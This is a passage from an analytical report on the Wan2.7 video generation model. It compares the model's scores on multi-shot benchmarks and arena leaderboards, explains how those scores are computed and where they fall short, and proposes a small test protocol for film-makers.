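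Camera control was Wan2.7's clearest weakness. It scored 0.617 for following instructions about shot size, angle and movement, by far the lowest of the five commercial systems. Among the open models, Wan2.2 scored 0.957 when it worked from storyboards, and LongLive scored 0.956 despite placing people and objects correctly only 29% of the time. Both beat every commercial system, yet the paper concludes that open models have less control of the camera. The exact figure for Wan2.7 therefore deserves little weight, but the weakness is probably real, since the other four commercial systems scored between 0.732 and 0.846 on the same scripts.

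Wan2.7's score dropped only slightly on longer scripts. It scored 73.5 on scripts of up to four shots, 71.7 on scripts of five to ten and 72.1 on scripts of 11 to 15. Kling started level with Wan2.7 but fell to 70.0. Because missing shots reduce the whole score, Wan2.7 must have produced nearly all the shots even in the longest scripts, unless its other scores rose enough to offset the loss.

### Sixth place on CAST-Bench

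Liu and colleagues tested whether each sound in a video comes from the right source. Their 900 prompts fall into nine equal groups, including speech, animals, instruments and background music. Of the 900, 439 are for a single shot and 461 are for two to nine shots. Clips last about 10 seconds, and each model had three attempts at each prompt. Faces, sound quality, the presence of the requested sounds, the right person speaking and the right words each count for 10% of the total score, and the rest of the 18 measures make up the other half.

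| Model | Single-shot total | Multi-shot total | Subject consistency | Faces | Spoken lines | Emotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seedance 2.5 | 78.1 | 73.2 | 0.913 | 62.5 | 0.715 | 0.842 |
| Seedance 2.0 | 78.0 | 72.1 | 0.920 | 59.5 | 0.589 | 0.743 |
| MiniMax-H3 | 77.9 | 69.4 | 0.910 | 39.5 | 0.669 | 0.872 |
| HappyHorse 1.1 | 77.4 | 66.4 | 0.903 | 38.4 | 0.413 | 0.786 |
| Kling 3.0 Omni | 69.8 | 60.2 | 0.891 | 40.4 | 0.527 | 0.771 |
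| **Wan2.7** | 70.4 | 59.8 | 0.922 | 43.3 | 0.343 | 0.623 |
| Kling 3.0 | 68.7 | 57.9 | 0.913 | 37.8 | 0.471 | 0.683 |
| Veo 3.1 | 74.5 | 56.9 | 0.919 | 27.1 | 0.356 | 0.760 |
| LTX-2.5 | 73.6 | 56.1 | 0.882 | 25.6 | 0.552 | 0.861 |

*The last four columns are for multi-shot prompts.*

Of the nine models, Wan2.7 scores highest for subject consistency and third-highest for faces, but lowest for spoken lines and for emotion. When all 18 measures are put on a scale of 0 to 100, it averages 79.4 on the ten that concern the picture, which ranks fifth, and 46.4 on the eight that concern sound, which ranks last.

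Wan2.7 finished 13.5 points behind Seedance 2.5. The published weights reproduce Wan2.7's total, so they can be used to break down the gap. Sound accounts for 9.9 of the points, including 3.7 for wrong words in the spoken lines, and faces account for another 1.9. Wan2.7 was ahead on three picture measures: visual appeal, subject consistency and whether the described characters appear at all.

Its fall from single-shot to multi-shot prompts has a similar explanation. The score for spoken lines dropped from 0.749 to 0.343, the score for the right person speaking from 7.5 to 5.0 out of 10, and the score for requested sounds from 0.708 to 0.537. Those three drops account for 8.3 of the 10.6 points it lost. The movement score also fell, from 0.937 to 0.632, although one of the five questions used to calculate it is whether an action has a clear beginning and end, which is harder to show in a two-second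 shot.

Liu and colleagues also plot the scores by number of shots. Wan2.7 falls from 70.43 at one shot to 56.79 at nine, a bigger drop than Seedance 2.0's (78.03 to 69.97) and a slightly smaller one than Kling's (68.74 to 53.37). The nine-shot scores are based on only eight prompts. For all three models, the largest drop comes between one shot and two, and after that the scores go up and down. Part of that first drop comes from the scoring, since single-shot and multi-shot totals use different weights and the benchmark penalizes late lip movements particularly heavily, which were far more common in multi-shot clips.

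In both benchmarks, adding more cuts to a clip that already has some lowers Wan2.7's performance relatively little, even in long scripts. *MSAVBench* has no single-shot scripts, so it could not measure the drop that comes with the first cut.

### What the consistency scores can and can't detect

A top score for subject consistency sounds like evidence for Alibaba's claim about characters who stay the same. It is weaker than it looks. According to Liu and colleagues' appendix, the benchmark cuts the subject out of the background separately within each shot and turns each frame of it into a list of numbers, f. It then scores frame t by comparing it with the first frame and with the one before:

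score = ½ [cos(f_t, f_1) + cos(f_t, f_{t−1})]

Suppose the woman's red coat is plain throughout one shot and has a belt throughout the next. If "first frame" means the first frame of each shot, the score is close to 1 because the coat stays the same within each shot, even though it changed at the cut.

The paper's main text says the measure covers stability both within and across shots, but the results suggest it covers only stability within shots. Comparing frames across cuts should lower the score because the view changes, yet the average across the nine models was 0.908 for multi-shot clips and 0.901 for single-shot ones. The differences in score are tiny in any case, with Wan2.7 only 0.002 ahead of Seedance 2.0.

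On single-shot prompts, Wan2.7 had the lowest subject consistency of all 12 models, at 0.816, and the lowest background consistency. Unrequested cuts may be the cause. According to Alibaba's documentation, the model may cut to a new shot unless the prompt forbids it. The benchmark checks for cuts only in multi-shot clips, so a cut in a single-shot clip would count as a sudden change in the subject. Without shot counts for the single-shot clips, this explanation remains a guess.

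Zhang, Zhu and Chen (2026) give another reason for caution in *Towards Subject Consistency over Dynamic Subject Sets in Video Generation*. They made simple 30-second animations in which 20 shapes cross the screen, and made a growing share of the shapes vanish, appear from nowhere or turn into something else. The subject-consistency score from VBench, a widely used benchmark that compares whole frames, hardly changed. When they tested real models, LongLive got the best VBench score in their table, 97.98 out of 100, although 46% of the subjects they tracked in its videos had at least one such fault. CAST-Bench removes the background first, which should make it more sensitive than VBench, but averaging similarities can still hide a short, obvious error.

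CAST-Bench's face score is a better test of character consistency across cuts. It groups all the faces in a clip into identities, then checks whether the number of identities matches the prompt (40% of the score) and whether each stays stable (60%). If a woman looks like a different person in the close-up, the software should count two women instead of one. Wan2.7 ranked third with 43.3, about 16 points below Seedance 2.0 and 19 below Seedance 2.5.

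*MSAVBench* compares the main character directly between pairs of shots and combines the result with scores for backgrounds, style, lighting and colour. Wan2.7 scored 0.803, fourth of the five commercial systems but only 0.005 behind Seedance 2.0. This method has a different flaw, because scores based on similarity between shots rise when a model simply repeats the previous framing, as *CaT-Movie* (2026) points out. A film in which the woman stands at the same distance in every shot would outscore one that moves from a long shot to a close-up, even if her face were equally consistent in both. That may be why LongLive, which has poor layout scores, has the highest visual consistency in the table, at 0.857.

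*CaT-Movie* proposes measuring consistency only across cuts that change to the planned new view, and asking a judge whether a returning character is the same person. Neither benchmark that tested Wan2.7 does this. Together, their scores place Wan2.7 somewhere in the middle of the commercial models for character consistency, with Seedance ahead on faces.

### The spoken lines

The benchmark results conflict most on speech. On *MSAVBench*, Wan2.7 had the lowest word error rate of any commercial system, at 0.49, which converts to an accuracy of 0.51. On CAST-Bench, its accuracy was 0.343, the lowest of any model. Seedance 2.0 scored higher on CAST-Bench (0.589) than on *MSAVBench* (0.46 after the same conversion).

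The amount of dialogue may explain part of this. In one three-shot example prompt from Liu and colleagues, an executive shouts 23 words in the first shot. That takes nine seconds at an ordinary speaking speed of about 150 words a minute, and the whole clip lasts ten. The model has to make the man talk unnaturally fast, let his speech run into the next shot or drop some of the words. The paper lists clipped lines among the recurring failures. If Wan2.7 handles long lines worse than its rivals, they would lower its score quickly. Overlong dialogue can't be the whole explanation, because Seedance 2.5 scored 0.715 on the same prompts.

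The benchmarks also differ in transcription software and languages. *MSAVBench* has dialogue in six languages, while CAST-Bench's 100 speech prompts use nine, with 79 in English or Chinese. They may also have tested different versions of the model, because *MSAVBench* appeared before Alibaba's June version of Wan2.7-t2v and CAST-Bench could have used either version. These differences don't establish which result is closer to what a film-maker would get, and a short test with the film's own lines would be more informative than either.

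A separate breakdown of CAST-Bench's speech prompts shows that cuts matter more than the number of speakers. Wan2.7 averaged 70.6 across the sound measures with one speaker and no cuts, 49.4 with one speaker and several shots, and 46.7 with a second speaker added. Both multi-shot averages were the lowest of the nine models. The station script is much less demanding than these prompts because it has only one line of two words. But the voice has to convey relief, and Wan2.7 also came last on emotion.

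Both benchmarks found that Wan2.7 synchronizes sound with video less accurately than Seedance 2.0. They use the same software, Synchformer, to estimate the gap between a sound and the event that causes it. Wan2.7's gap was 0.43 seconds on MSAVBench, about three times Seedance 2.0's, and 0.317 seconds on CAST-Bench, about four times Seedance 2.0's. A thud that comes a third of a second after a suitcase lands is noticeably late, but an editor can often fix it by moving the sound.

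### Why the gap is so much wider on CAST-Bench

The obvious suspect is the weighting. These are the shares that different things have in each total:

| Share of the total | MSAVBench | CAST-Bench, multi-shot |
|---|---|---|
| All sound | 36% | 55% |
| Speech, including lips and emotion | 9% | 32% |
| Correct words alone | 2% | 10% |
| Narrative coherence | 9% | 0% |
| Positions of people and objects | 18% | 0% |
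| Camera instructions | 9% | 0% |

*The figure for words on MSAVBench assumes that its four speech measures count equally.*

Despite its name, CAST-Bench's Camera Match measure only counts shots. The benchmark therefore doesn't measure Wan2.7's weakness with the camera or its fairly good layout within shots, and focuses on sound.

However, the share of the total score given to sound explains little of the difference. If CAST-Bench gave sound 36% of the total, as *MSAVBench* does, and averaged its measures equally within sound and within picture, Wan2.7 would still be about 11 points behind Seedance 2.0, down from 12. Most of the difference comes from what the two benchmarks measure as sound. In *MSAVBench*, consistent background music counts as much as all speech measures combined, and Wan2.7 does well on music. It also beat Seedance 2.0 there on words, on matching speech to the visible speaker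 and on keeping a speaker's voice the same. CAST-Bench gives speech more weight, and Wan2.7 did much worse on speech there.

Clip length matters mainly for dialogue. Shots are about the same length on both benchmarks, averaging 2.2 seconds in CAST-Bench's multi-shot prompts (4.5 shots in 10 seconds) and about two seconds on *MSAVBench*. But *MSAVBench* clips are five seconds longer, which leaves more time for the same number of spoken words.

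Producing the right number of shots counts for less than 4% of the total score on CAST-Bench, so Veo 3.1 could finish close behind Wan2.7 despite a shot-count score of 0.571, against Wan2.7's 0.894. MSAVBench's penalty for missing shots would have lowered Veo's score far more. The treatment of missing shots can't explain the gap between Wan2.7 and Seedance 2.0, because their shot-count scores are almost equal.

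The choice of judges probably doesn't explain the difference between Wan2.7's two scores. For CAST-Bench, Liu and colleagues use two of Alibaba's Qwen models to judge pictures and sound. *MSAVBench* uses Qwen for pictures and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro for sound. If Qwen models favoured Alibaba's videos, Wan2.7's CAST-Bench score would be too high, but it is the lower of the two.

A fairer worry is that staff at Alibaba's Tongyi Lab helped write *MSAVBench*, whose designers chose which scripts to keep and what to measure. *CAST-Bench* lists only university affiliations. Still, *MSAVBench* ranked a ByteDance model first and an open model with storyboards slightly ahead of Wan2.7, so it seems unlikely that the benchmark was meant to promote Wan2.7. Alibaba's researchers may simply prioritize the same things in a benchmark that its engineers prioritize in a model, and spoken lines may not be a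 high priority for either group.

### How well the scores match human opinion

For *MSAVBench*, 30 specialists made 1,200 comparisons between pairs of videos, picking the better one without knowing which model had made it. The resulting ranking of the 16 systems had a correlation of 0.915 with the automatic ranking. That is high, but the systems' totals range from 54 to 76, so the best are fairly easy to tell from the worst. The 120 possible pairings of systems got an average of ten comparisons each, which is too few to settle the order of Wan2.7, Kling, HappyHorse and Sora, whose totals are within about a point of one another.

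A smaller group checked three of the measures separately. The correlations were 0.850 for narrative coherence, 0.767 for layout across shots and 0.786 for layout within a shot. Asking an AI model directly for a narrative coherence score gave a correlation of only 0.600, so breaking the question into specific yes-or-no items helped.

Liu and colleagues ran a test that was harder in one respect because it compared individual videos. Three people scored 50 videos from each model, and their scores had a correlation with the automatic totals of 0.833 for single-shot clips and 0.784 for multi-shot ones. On separate measures, the correlation was 0.872 for whether the right person was speaking, 0.767 for the timing of sounds and only 0.602 for believable movement. The people answered the same questions as the automatic judge, so their agreement suggests that the judge usually answers correctly. It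 doesn't show that viewers would give the same things the same weight. For example, someone who watches with the sound off or plans to replace the dialogue would rank Wan2.7 higher.

The choice of prompts seems to matter little. When Liu and colleagues used only a quarter of them, the scores for Seedance 2.0, Wan2.7 and Kling 3.0 changed by less than three points and their ranking stayed the same.

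### Wan2.7 as a part of other systems

Both benchmarks evaluate single clips. *Any Time, Any Space* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six methods for making a film shot by shot through separate requests. The methods ranged from simply continuing each clip from an image to using planning tools that choose what each new shot should carry over. The study ran every method with the video models Wan2.7, Wan3.0, HappyHorse 1.0 and MiniMax-H3.

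Wan2.7 had the lowest score for consistency across shots with all six methods. The next-lowest model scored about 0.05 higher each time, and the scores ranged from 0.348 to 0.584. The researchers kept the prompts and length the same only among methods using the same model, so some of that gap may come from different settings.

The comparison between methods is sounder, and more useful to anyone who has already chosen Wan2.7. Image continuation scored 0.348 and the researchers' own method scored 0.486, a gain almost three times the gap to the next model. Their method builds a 3D record of each place and a separate record of each event. When the story returns to a place, the system renders it from the new camera position and gives the image to the video model as a guide. The system adds a new clip to its records only if the clip passes a check. A clip that fails can still appear in the film,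 but it doesn't influence later shots.

### What happens to the suitcase

CAST-Bench checks that the right characters appear, and *MSAVBench* checks the main character's position and hands from shot to shot, but neither tracks an object's condition through the story. In the station script, for example, the woman puts her suitcase down in the third shot. If she is holding it again in the fourth, with no sign that she picked it up, the audience will probably notice.

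*PersonaShot* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark for this kind of continuity but does not test Wan2.7. The benchmark uses about 1,000 sequences from real films and videos, averaging 5.3 shots each. It measures, among other things, whether objects keep their state between shots, whether a character's emotions develop sensibly, and whether two people in separate close-ups seem to be looking at each other. The last measure would matter in the sitting-room scene, where the man and the woman each speak alone in the frame.

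The models it did test handled objects much better than emotion. Seedance, the best of them, scored 0.928 for keeping objects in the right state but 0.617 for emotional development, and HoloCine scored 0.862 and 0.343. The high object scores need some care, because HoloCine emptied a full glass between shots in its own developers' example. Most objects in most shots don't change, so a model can score well by leaving everything as it was and still fail when the story requires a change. The check against human opinion also covered only 25 sequences, with a correlation of 0.74 for object state. A test of Wan2.7 would need scripts in which something has to change and stay changed, like the suitcase on the pavement.

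## Arena rankings and tests by users

Arena rankings compare models by viewers' preferences rather than by criteria that a benchmark's designers chose. Viewers watch two videos that different models made from the same prompt, without seeing the models' names, and choose the one they prefer.

Two companies, Arena (formerly LMArena) and Artificial Analysis, run large arenas for video. On Arena, anyone can type a prompt or upload a picture, watch two anonymous results and vote. Artificial Analysis uses its own set of prompts and counts only votes from evaluators it has screened, according to its *Video Generation Benchmarking Methodology*.

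### How votes become a rating

Simply counting wins would be unfair to a model that happened to face strong opponents. Artificial Analysis therefore fits a Bradley–Terry model to all the votes at once. Each video model gets a rating, R, and the chance that a viewer prefers A to B depends only on the gap between their ratings:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

The fit finds the ratings that make the recorded votes most likely. It can also compare models that viewers have never compared directly. If viewers prefer A to B 60% of the time, the odds are 1.5 to 1. If they prefer B to C just as often, the odds for A over C should be 1.5 × 1.5, or 2.25 to 1, so A should win 69% of the time. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) mentions Bradley–Terry fits for several of its other arenas, and its video ratings appear to use the same scale, so the formula should be reasonably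 accurate for them too.

On December 1, 2026, Arena gave Wan2.7's image-to-video model 1,429 points and Seedance 2.0 1,479. With a 50-point gap, Wan2.7's expected share of votes between the two is 1/(1 + 10^(50/400)), or about 43%. With a 200-point gap, the lower-rated model's share would be about 24%.

Only differences between ratings on the same board are meaningful, because each site chooses its own baseline. Artificial Analysis set Seedance 1.5 Pro at 1,000 points on its August image-to-video board and Kling 3.0 at 1,000 on its October board. Models rated 1,085 on one site and 1,429 on another could therefore be equally good.

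### Where Wan2.7 ranked

Neither Arena nor Artificial Analysis seems to have ranked Wan2.7 when it came out in April. Arena added the text-to-video model on May 29 and the image-to-video model on June 23. A version of Artificial Analysis' *Text to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)* from around May or June still listed Wan2.6, in 15th place, but not Wan2.7.

The widely varying ranks since then come from different boards and dates:

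| Board | Date in 2026 | Wan2.7 | Seedance 2.0 | HappyHorse | Kling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena, text-to-video | May 30 | 3rd | – | – | – |
| Arena, text-to-video | Early September | 19th or 21st of 48 (1,341 or 1,328) | 1,479 | 1,427 | 1,219 (best entry) |
| Arena, image-to-video | June 24 | 5th (1,434) | – | – | – |
| Arena, image-to-video | December 1 | 14th of 51 (1,429) | 1,479 | 1,443 (1.0) | 1,498 (4.0) |
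| Artificial Analysis, text-to-video with sound | August | 4th (about 1,163) | 1,225 | 1,151 (1.1) | 1,113 (3.0) |
| Artificial Analysis, image-to-video with sound | August | 7th of 31 (1,085) | 1,191 | 1,106 (1.1) | 1,072 (3.0) |

The August text-to-video figures are second-hand. They are quoted by invideo (2026), a company that sells video tools, and its table doesn't name the arena. The separate ranking for video with sound suggests that it is Artificial Analysis.

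The image-to-video figures for August come from Artificial Analysis' *Image to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)*. Wan2.7's score had a margin of error of 8 points either way, and three other models, including HappyHorse 1.0, were one point behind it, so it could have ranked anywhere from seventh to tenth. Its improvement over Wan2.6, which had 892 points, is much clearer. Viewers should prefer Wan2.7's clips to Wan2.6's about 75% of the time, and to Seedance 2.0's about 35% of the time.

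On Arena's image-to-video board, Wan2.7 fell nine places in five months while losing only 5 points. At least eight of the thirteen models above it on December 1 had joined the board after it, including Wan3.0, which was sixth. Film-makers now have better alternatives, though Wan2.7's clips are no worse than they were in June.

By October, Artificial Analysis no longer listed Wan2.7, and its *AA-Video-I2V v1.1* board ranked Wan3.0 fifth. The company removes some older models when it revises a ranking, but it gives no reason for Wan2.7's absence.

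Wan2.7 has no published rank on Arena's video-editing leaderboard. Arena's changelog from April 21 to October 26 lists the addition of Wan3.0 to that leaderboard, but not Wan2.7. Artificial Analysis also ranks video editing, and Atlas Cloud's *Wan 3.0 Tops the Video Edit Arena* quotes an August snapshot with Wan3.0 in first place but gives no figure for Wan2.7.

The only editing result for Wan2.7 comes from a third site, DesignArena. *Alibaba's Wan2.7 Video Generation Model Tops DesignArena Rankings, Significantly Outperforms Grok Imagine*, from openclaweco, reports that Wan2.7 came first there with 1,334 points, 68 more than Grok Imagine. That gap corresponds to Wan2.7 winning about 60% of votes between the two. The page is an undated repost, so the result still needs to be verified.

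PonPon, which sells access to video models, is almost certainly wrong that Wan2.7 debuted at the top of Artificial Analysis' text-to-video ranking with 1,762 points. Magic Hour (2026) copied that ranking on April 6, three days after the release. Wan2.7 was not in the top five, and the highest score was 1,274.

The scores in PonPon's *AI Video Benchmarks Explained* are also inconsistent. It gives LTX-2.3 Pro 1,484 points and Kling 3.0 only 1,247, which would make LTX the clear favourite, but LTX-2.3 Pro was more than 130 points behind Kling on Artificial Analysis' own leaderboard for video with sound.

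### What third place meant

According to a machine-written summary on the website traeai (2026), the version dated April 25 ranked third in text-to-video. Arena's original post, published on May 30 and copied below the summary, states that the model "is #3 on the Text-to-Video Arena". Arena did not mention laboratories, so it meant third among models.

On Arena's May 12 board, a ByteDance model ranked first with 1,457 points, and a model from Alibaba-ATH, the Alibaba unit behind HappyHorse, ranked second with 1,435. Arena added no other text-to-video model before Wan2.7. Because Arena counts Alibaba-ATH and the Wan team separately, third place among models would also have meant third place among laboratories for Wan2.7. If the two are counted as one company, Alibaba already held second place.

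The post doesn't give Wan2.7's rating, so its third place is hard to interpret. The models just below the top two had similar ratings. Google's best had 1,372 points, and the margins of error were wide enough that six models could have been third. Arena publishes each model's range of possible places beside its rank, so "third" may mean either Wan2.7's position in the list or the highest place within its margin of error.

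By early September, Wan2.7 ranked much lower. Arena's board from that time lists companies but not models, and two Alibaba entries could be Wan2.7. The one in 19th place is more likely. It had 23,025 votes, fewer than the 24,738 that an older Alibaba model with a similar rating had in May. Vote counts for established models usually rise, so the entry is probably not that older model.

If so, models added to the leaderboard after May explain about half of the fall. Eight of them ranked above Wan2.7 in September, which alone would have moved it from third to 11th. Wan2.7 also fell behind eight older models from Google, OpenAI and xAI, with ratings between 1,342 and 1,367. All eight were within 26 points of Wan2.7, so a small drop in its rating after its first few thousand votes could have put it below them.

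The two arenas still rank Wan2.7's text-to-video model differently. In August, it was fourth for video with sound on Artificial Analysis, 50 points ahead of Kling 3.0 and 65 ahead of Google's Veo 3.1. On Arena, many older models were level with it or slightly ahead. The sites use different prompts and voters, and they may have tested different versions of Wan2.7. Each rank reflects how the model did under that site's conditions, so averaging the two would be misleading.

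### What the voters see

Arena users write their own prompts, so the votes are closer to everyday use, but nobody controls how many prompts are for multi-shot videos. Arena ranks clips with and without sound on the same leaderboard, where Veo 3 has one entry marked as having audio and another without that mark.

Arena doesn't state a standard clip length in its ranking, but length can be estimated from cost. The median Wan2.7 video on the image-to-video board cost $0.80, which pays for about 8 seconds at 720p (about $0.10 a second) or 5 seconds at 1080p ($0.15 a second). Seedance 2.0's median cost of $1.51 would pay for 10 seconds at its August price. Viewers may therefore have compared clips of different lengths, and a Wan2.7 clip of 5 to 8 seconds has room for only two shots at the station script's pace.

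Under its current method, Artificial Analysis compares 10-second videos, made at 1080p where the model allows it and with one fixed seed if the model accepts seeds. Voters can switch between the two videos in a single player and cannot vote until each has played for at least 8 seconds. On the boards with sound, the company asks voters to wear headphones and evens out the volume so that a loud clip has no advantage. For text-to-video, about one comparison in five is a test with an obvious answer. If an evaluator fails these tests, the company discards every vote from that session.

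The leaderboard for text-to-video with sound uses 1,000 prompts, spread evenly over ten uses, such as advertising and live-action film, and ten abilities, such as physics and lip movement. One ability, "Multi-Scene & Narrative", includes stories with several events, transitions between shots, and characters who stay the same from shot to shot.

This is the latest version of the method, and it is newer than Wan2.7's image-to-video score from August. In October, Artificial Analysis was still preparing a new image-to-video prompt set based on these categories, so it is unclear how many of the August prompts specified cuts.

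### How much a vote says about several shots

A clip in which a character's face obviously changes will probably lose votes, so arena ratings contain some information about consistency. But little of that information can be recovered from the overall rating.

Suppose a model matches its rival on nine of the ten abilities, winning 50% of those votes, and wins 80% of the votes on multi-shot prompts. Its overall share is 0.9 × 50% + 0.1 × 80%, or 53%, a rating lead of only 21 points. A 21-point difference could move Wan2.7 several ranks on a crowded leaderboard, but readers couldn't tell from the rating whether it came from multi-shot prompts or better lighting. Artificial Analysis publishes separate rankings for each ability once a category has enough votes. Those would be much more useful here, but the figures available for Wan2.7 are all overall ratings.

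Voters also choose the better of two clips even if both are unusable. If the woman's coat changes in both versions of the station scene, one of them still wins. A 60% win rate therefore doesn't mean that 60% of the clips would fit into a film.

Cuts can even be a disadvantage in an arena vote when the prompt doesn't clearly ask for several shots. A video generated as a single take has no cuts at which a character's appearance could change. If a model instead produces three well-composed shots, it might lose the vote because a woman's collar is different in the second.

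Arena votes also don't measure consistency between clips. Both sites rank text-to-video, image-to-video and editing, but neither has a board for generation from several references, which is what r2v does. The image-to-video boards come closest, because voters can judge how well the model preserves the person in the starting picture. But each vote concerns one short video, so voters can't check whether a character stays recognisable from one clip to the next. The rankings therefore don't test Alibaba's claim that the model keeps five characters consistent across videos.

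### Tests by users

Hands-on tests could fill this gap, but there are few good ones of Wan2.7-Video. No named film-maker or forum user appears to have published a test with several attempts at each prompt and a record of the failures. Most of the people who tested Wan2.7 sell access to it, and the reviewers without an obvious stake tested the previous or next version instead.

302.AI's test, which produced the handbag with the extra strap, is the most useful of the sellers' tests. *Wan2.7-Video实测* compares the model with Seedance 2.0 and concludes that Wan2.7 is too unstable for production work. The testers' main complaint is that Alibaba built ambitious editing features on a model whose basic generation was not good enough. 302.AI sells many models, so it loses little by criticising one of them, but it gains nothing either. Its verdict is therefore more credible than a seller's praise, although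 it rests on one result per prompt.

Wiro, another seller, presents five 5-second clips at 720p in *WAN 2.7 Video*, four made from text and one from a still image. Wiro looked at whether the model followed camera instructions and kept a scene coherent while things moved, and tells readers that the clips are not benchmark scores. The clips are a third of the maximum length, which is too short to show much about whether a character stays consistent across four or five shots.

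Dan Taylor-Watt's *AI video supertest*, from early 2026, is the English-language test closest to what a film-maker needs. It covers 15 models, including Wan2.6, and one of its five prompts contains a cut. In that prompt, an elderly woman holds a teacup and wears a gold signet ring, marked with the initials "SG", on her middle finger. The camera zooms out to show a room full of toy ducks and Christmas crackers. After the cut, the same woman is removing an appendix, dressed in surgical scrubs and wearing the ring on a necklace.

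This is a harder test of continuity than most benchmark scripts because the face has to stay the same in a new location and costume, and the same ring has to reappear in a new place. All the models failed to hang the ring on the necklace and turned it into a pendant instead. Taylor-Watt judged Veo 3.1 best at keeping the character and scenes consistent, while Kling 3.0 failed on consistency. Seedance 2.0 refused the prompt, so the test used an older Seedance model. Taylor-Watt found Wan2.6's second shot unsettling and compared it to the film *Being John Malkovich*.

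Wan2.6 had a similar problem with another prompt, for a clay frog that burps and then says "greetings!" It followed the main instructions, but the burp and the greeting came from two different mouths. Taylor-Watt describes one video per model for each prompt and doesn't say whether there were others, so any of these results could be due to one unlucky clip.

Chinese reviewers have since moved on to Wan3.0. 爱范儿 used it to make a music video of about 20 seconds in which several dancers often overlapped, and reported that their faces, clothes and positions stayed the same. The video was a single take, so it tested drift within a shot, not across cuts. For another clip, the reviewers supplied a first frame showing a man in a long black police coat and asked for strong changes of emotion. His face and clothes stayed the same, but the sound was less reliable, especially the sense of space in background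 noise. The review doesn't give the number of attempts.

Wei Linhua's test in DoNews' *实测｜想做AI视频，不知道用哪款模型*, from November 15, 2026, is better designed for a working film-maker. Wei compares Wan3.0, Seedance 2.5, Kling 4.0 and Vidu Q4 Preview, aiming to count failed attempts and judge how well each model follows instructions and preserves the supplied material. One prompt describes a kung fu fight between two women in an office, with timed actions and details such as a leopard-print coat and an orange handbag. Wei also reports that creators using newer models often complain that the lead's face changes from one shot to the next, a problem Alibaba had promised to fix with Wan2.7 seven months earlier.

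### A test for your own film

A film-maker can get a more relevant answer from a test of 20 clips than from any of these rankings. The test needs a few fixed scripts, several attempts at each, and a definition of success written before anyone watches the clips.

Four scripts with four shots each would cover the main difficulties:

- The station scene, which changes location and ends in a close-up.
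- The sitting-room scene, with two speakers in one place.
- A scene in which the woman takes off her coat in the second shot and must not be wearing it afterwards.
- A scene that leaves a kitchen and returns to it from another angle.

Running each script with five seeds gives 20 clips and 60 cuts. If the film has recurring characters, all the clips should use r2v with the same reference pictures. The length, resolution and prompt-rewriting setting should stay the same, and the tester should note the date and model version. The tester has to keep all the clips, including the bad ones. At 720p with image references, the 20 clips cost 180 yuan.

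At each cut, the tester pauses the video and fills in a checklist:

| Check | What counts as a failure |
|---|---|
| Timing | The cut is missing, or more than half a second early or late |
| Face | The character could be someone else |
| Clothes and hair | The coat gains a belt, or short hair becomes long |
| Objects | The suitcase changes shape, or is back in her hand after she put it down |
| Place | A door moves, or the rain stops for no reason |
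| Voice | It changes, or comes from the wrong person |

A face in a long shot may be too small to judge, so testers should be able to answer "can't tell". To catch gradual drift, they should compare each shot with both the reference picture and the previous shot.

A reasonable rule is that a clip is usable if the face, clothes and objects pass at all three cuts and every event happens in the right shot. An editor can often fix a late cut or bad sound, so those needn't disqualify a clip. Counting good cuts and usable clips separately is useful because one failed cut makes a clip unusable.

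Suppose 14 of the 20 clips are usable. The result is 70%, but another 20 clips might easily give 12 or 16. For a share p out of n clips, a standard 95% interval (the Wilson interval) is

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

With p = 0.7 and n = 20, this is (0.796 ± 0.223)/1.192, or about 48% to 85%. At the lower end, the film-maker would need about two attempts for each usable clip, and at the upper end barely more than one. More clips narrow the range slowly:

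| Usable clips | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 7 of 10 | 70% | 40–89% |
| 14 of 20 | 70% | 48–85% |
| 35 of 50 | 70% | 56–81% |
| 70 of 100 | 70% | 60–78% |

The formula assumes that the clips are independent, which isn't quite true when five of them share a script. If the model can't handle the coat coming off, all five may fail for the same reason, and the real uncertainty is then wider than the formula gives. Testers who can pay for more clips should add new scripts before adding seeds, although each script needs at least two seeds to distinguish a script the model can't handle from a chance failure.

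To compare Wan2.7 with another model, the tester gives both the same scripts and references, then pairs the clips. Someone else should rename the files and shuffle the order so the viewer doesn't know which model made which clip. For each pair, the viewer says which clip is better overall and which keeps people and objects more consistent. Arena votes combine these two judgments into one answer.

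A test with 20 pairs can detect only a large difference between two models. If one model wins 14, the confidence interval for its win rate is 48% to 85%, which includes 50%, so the two could be equally good. With 15 wins, the interval is 53% to 89%, which narrowly excludes 50%. Winning 75% of votes corresponds to a gap of about 190 rating points, roughly the gap between Wan2.6 and Wan2.7 on Artificial Analysis' image-to-video board. Detecting a gap of 50 points, like the one between Wan2.7 and Seedance 2.0 on Arena, would take about 200 pairs.
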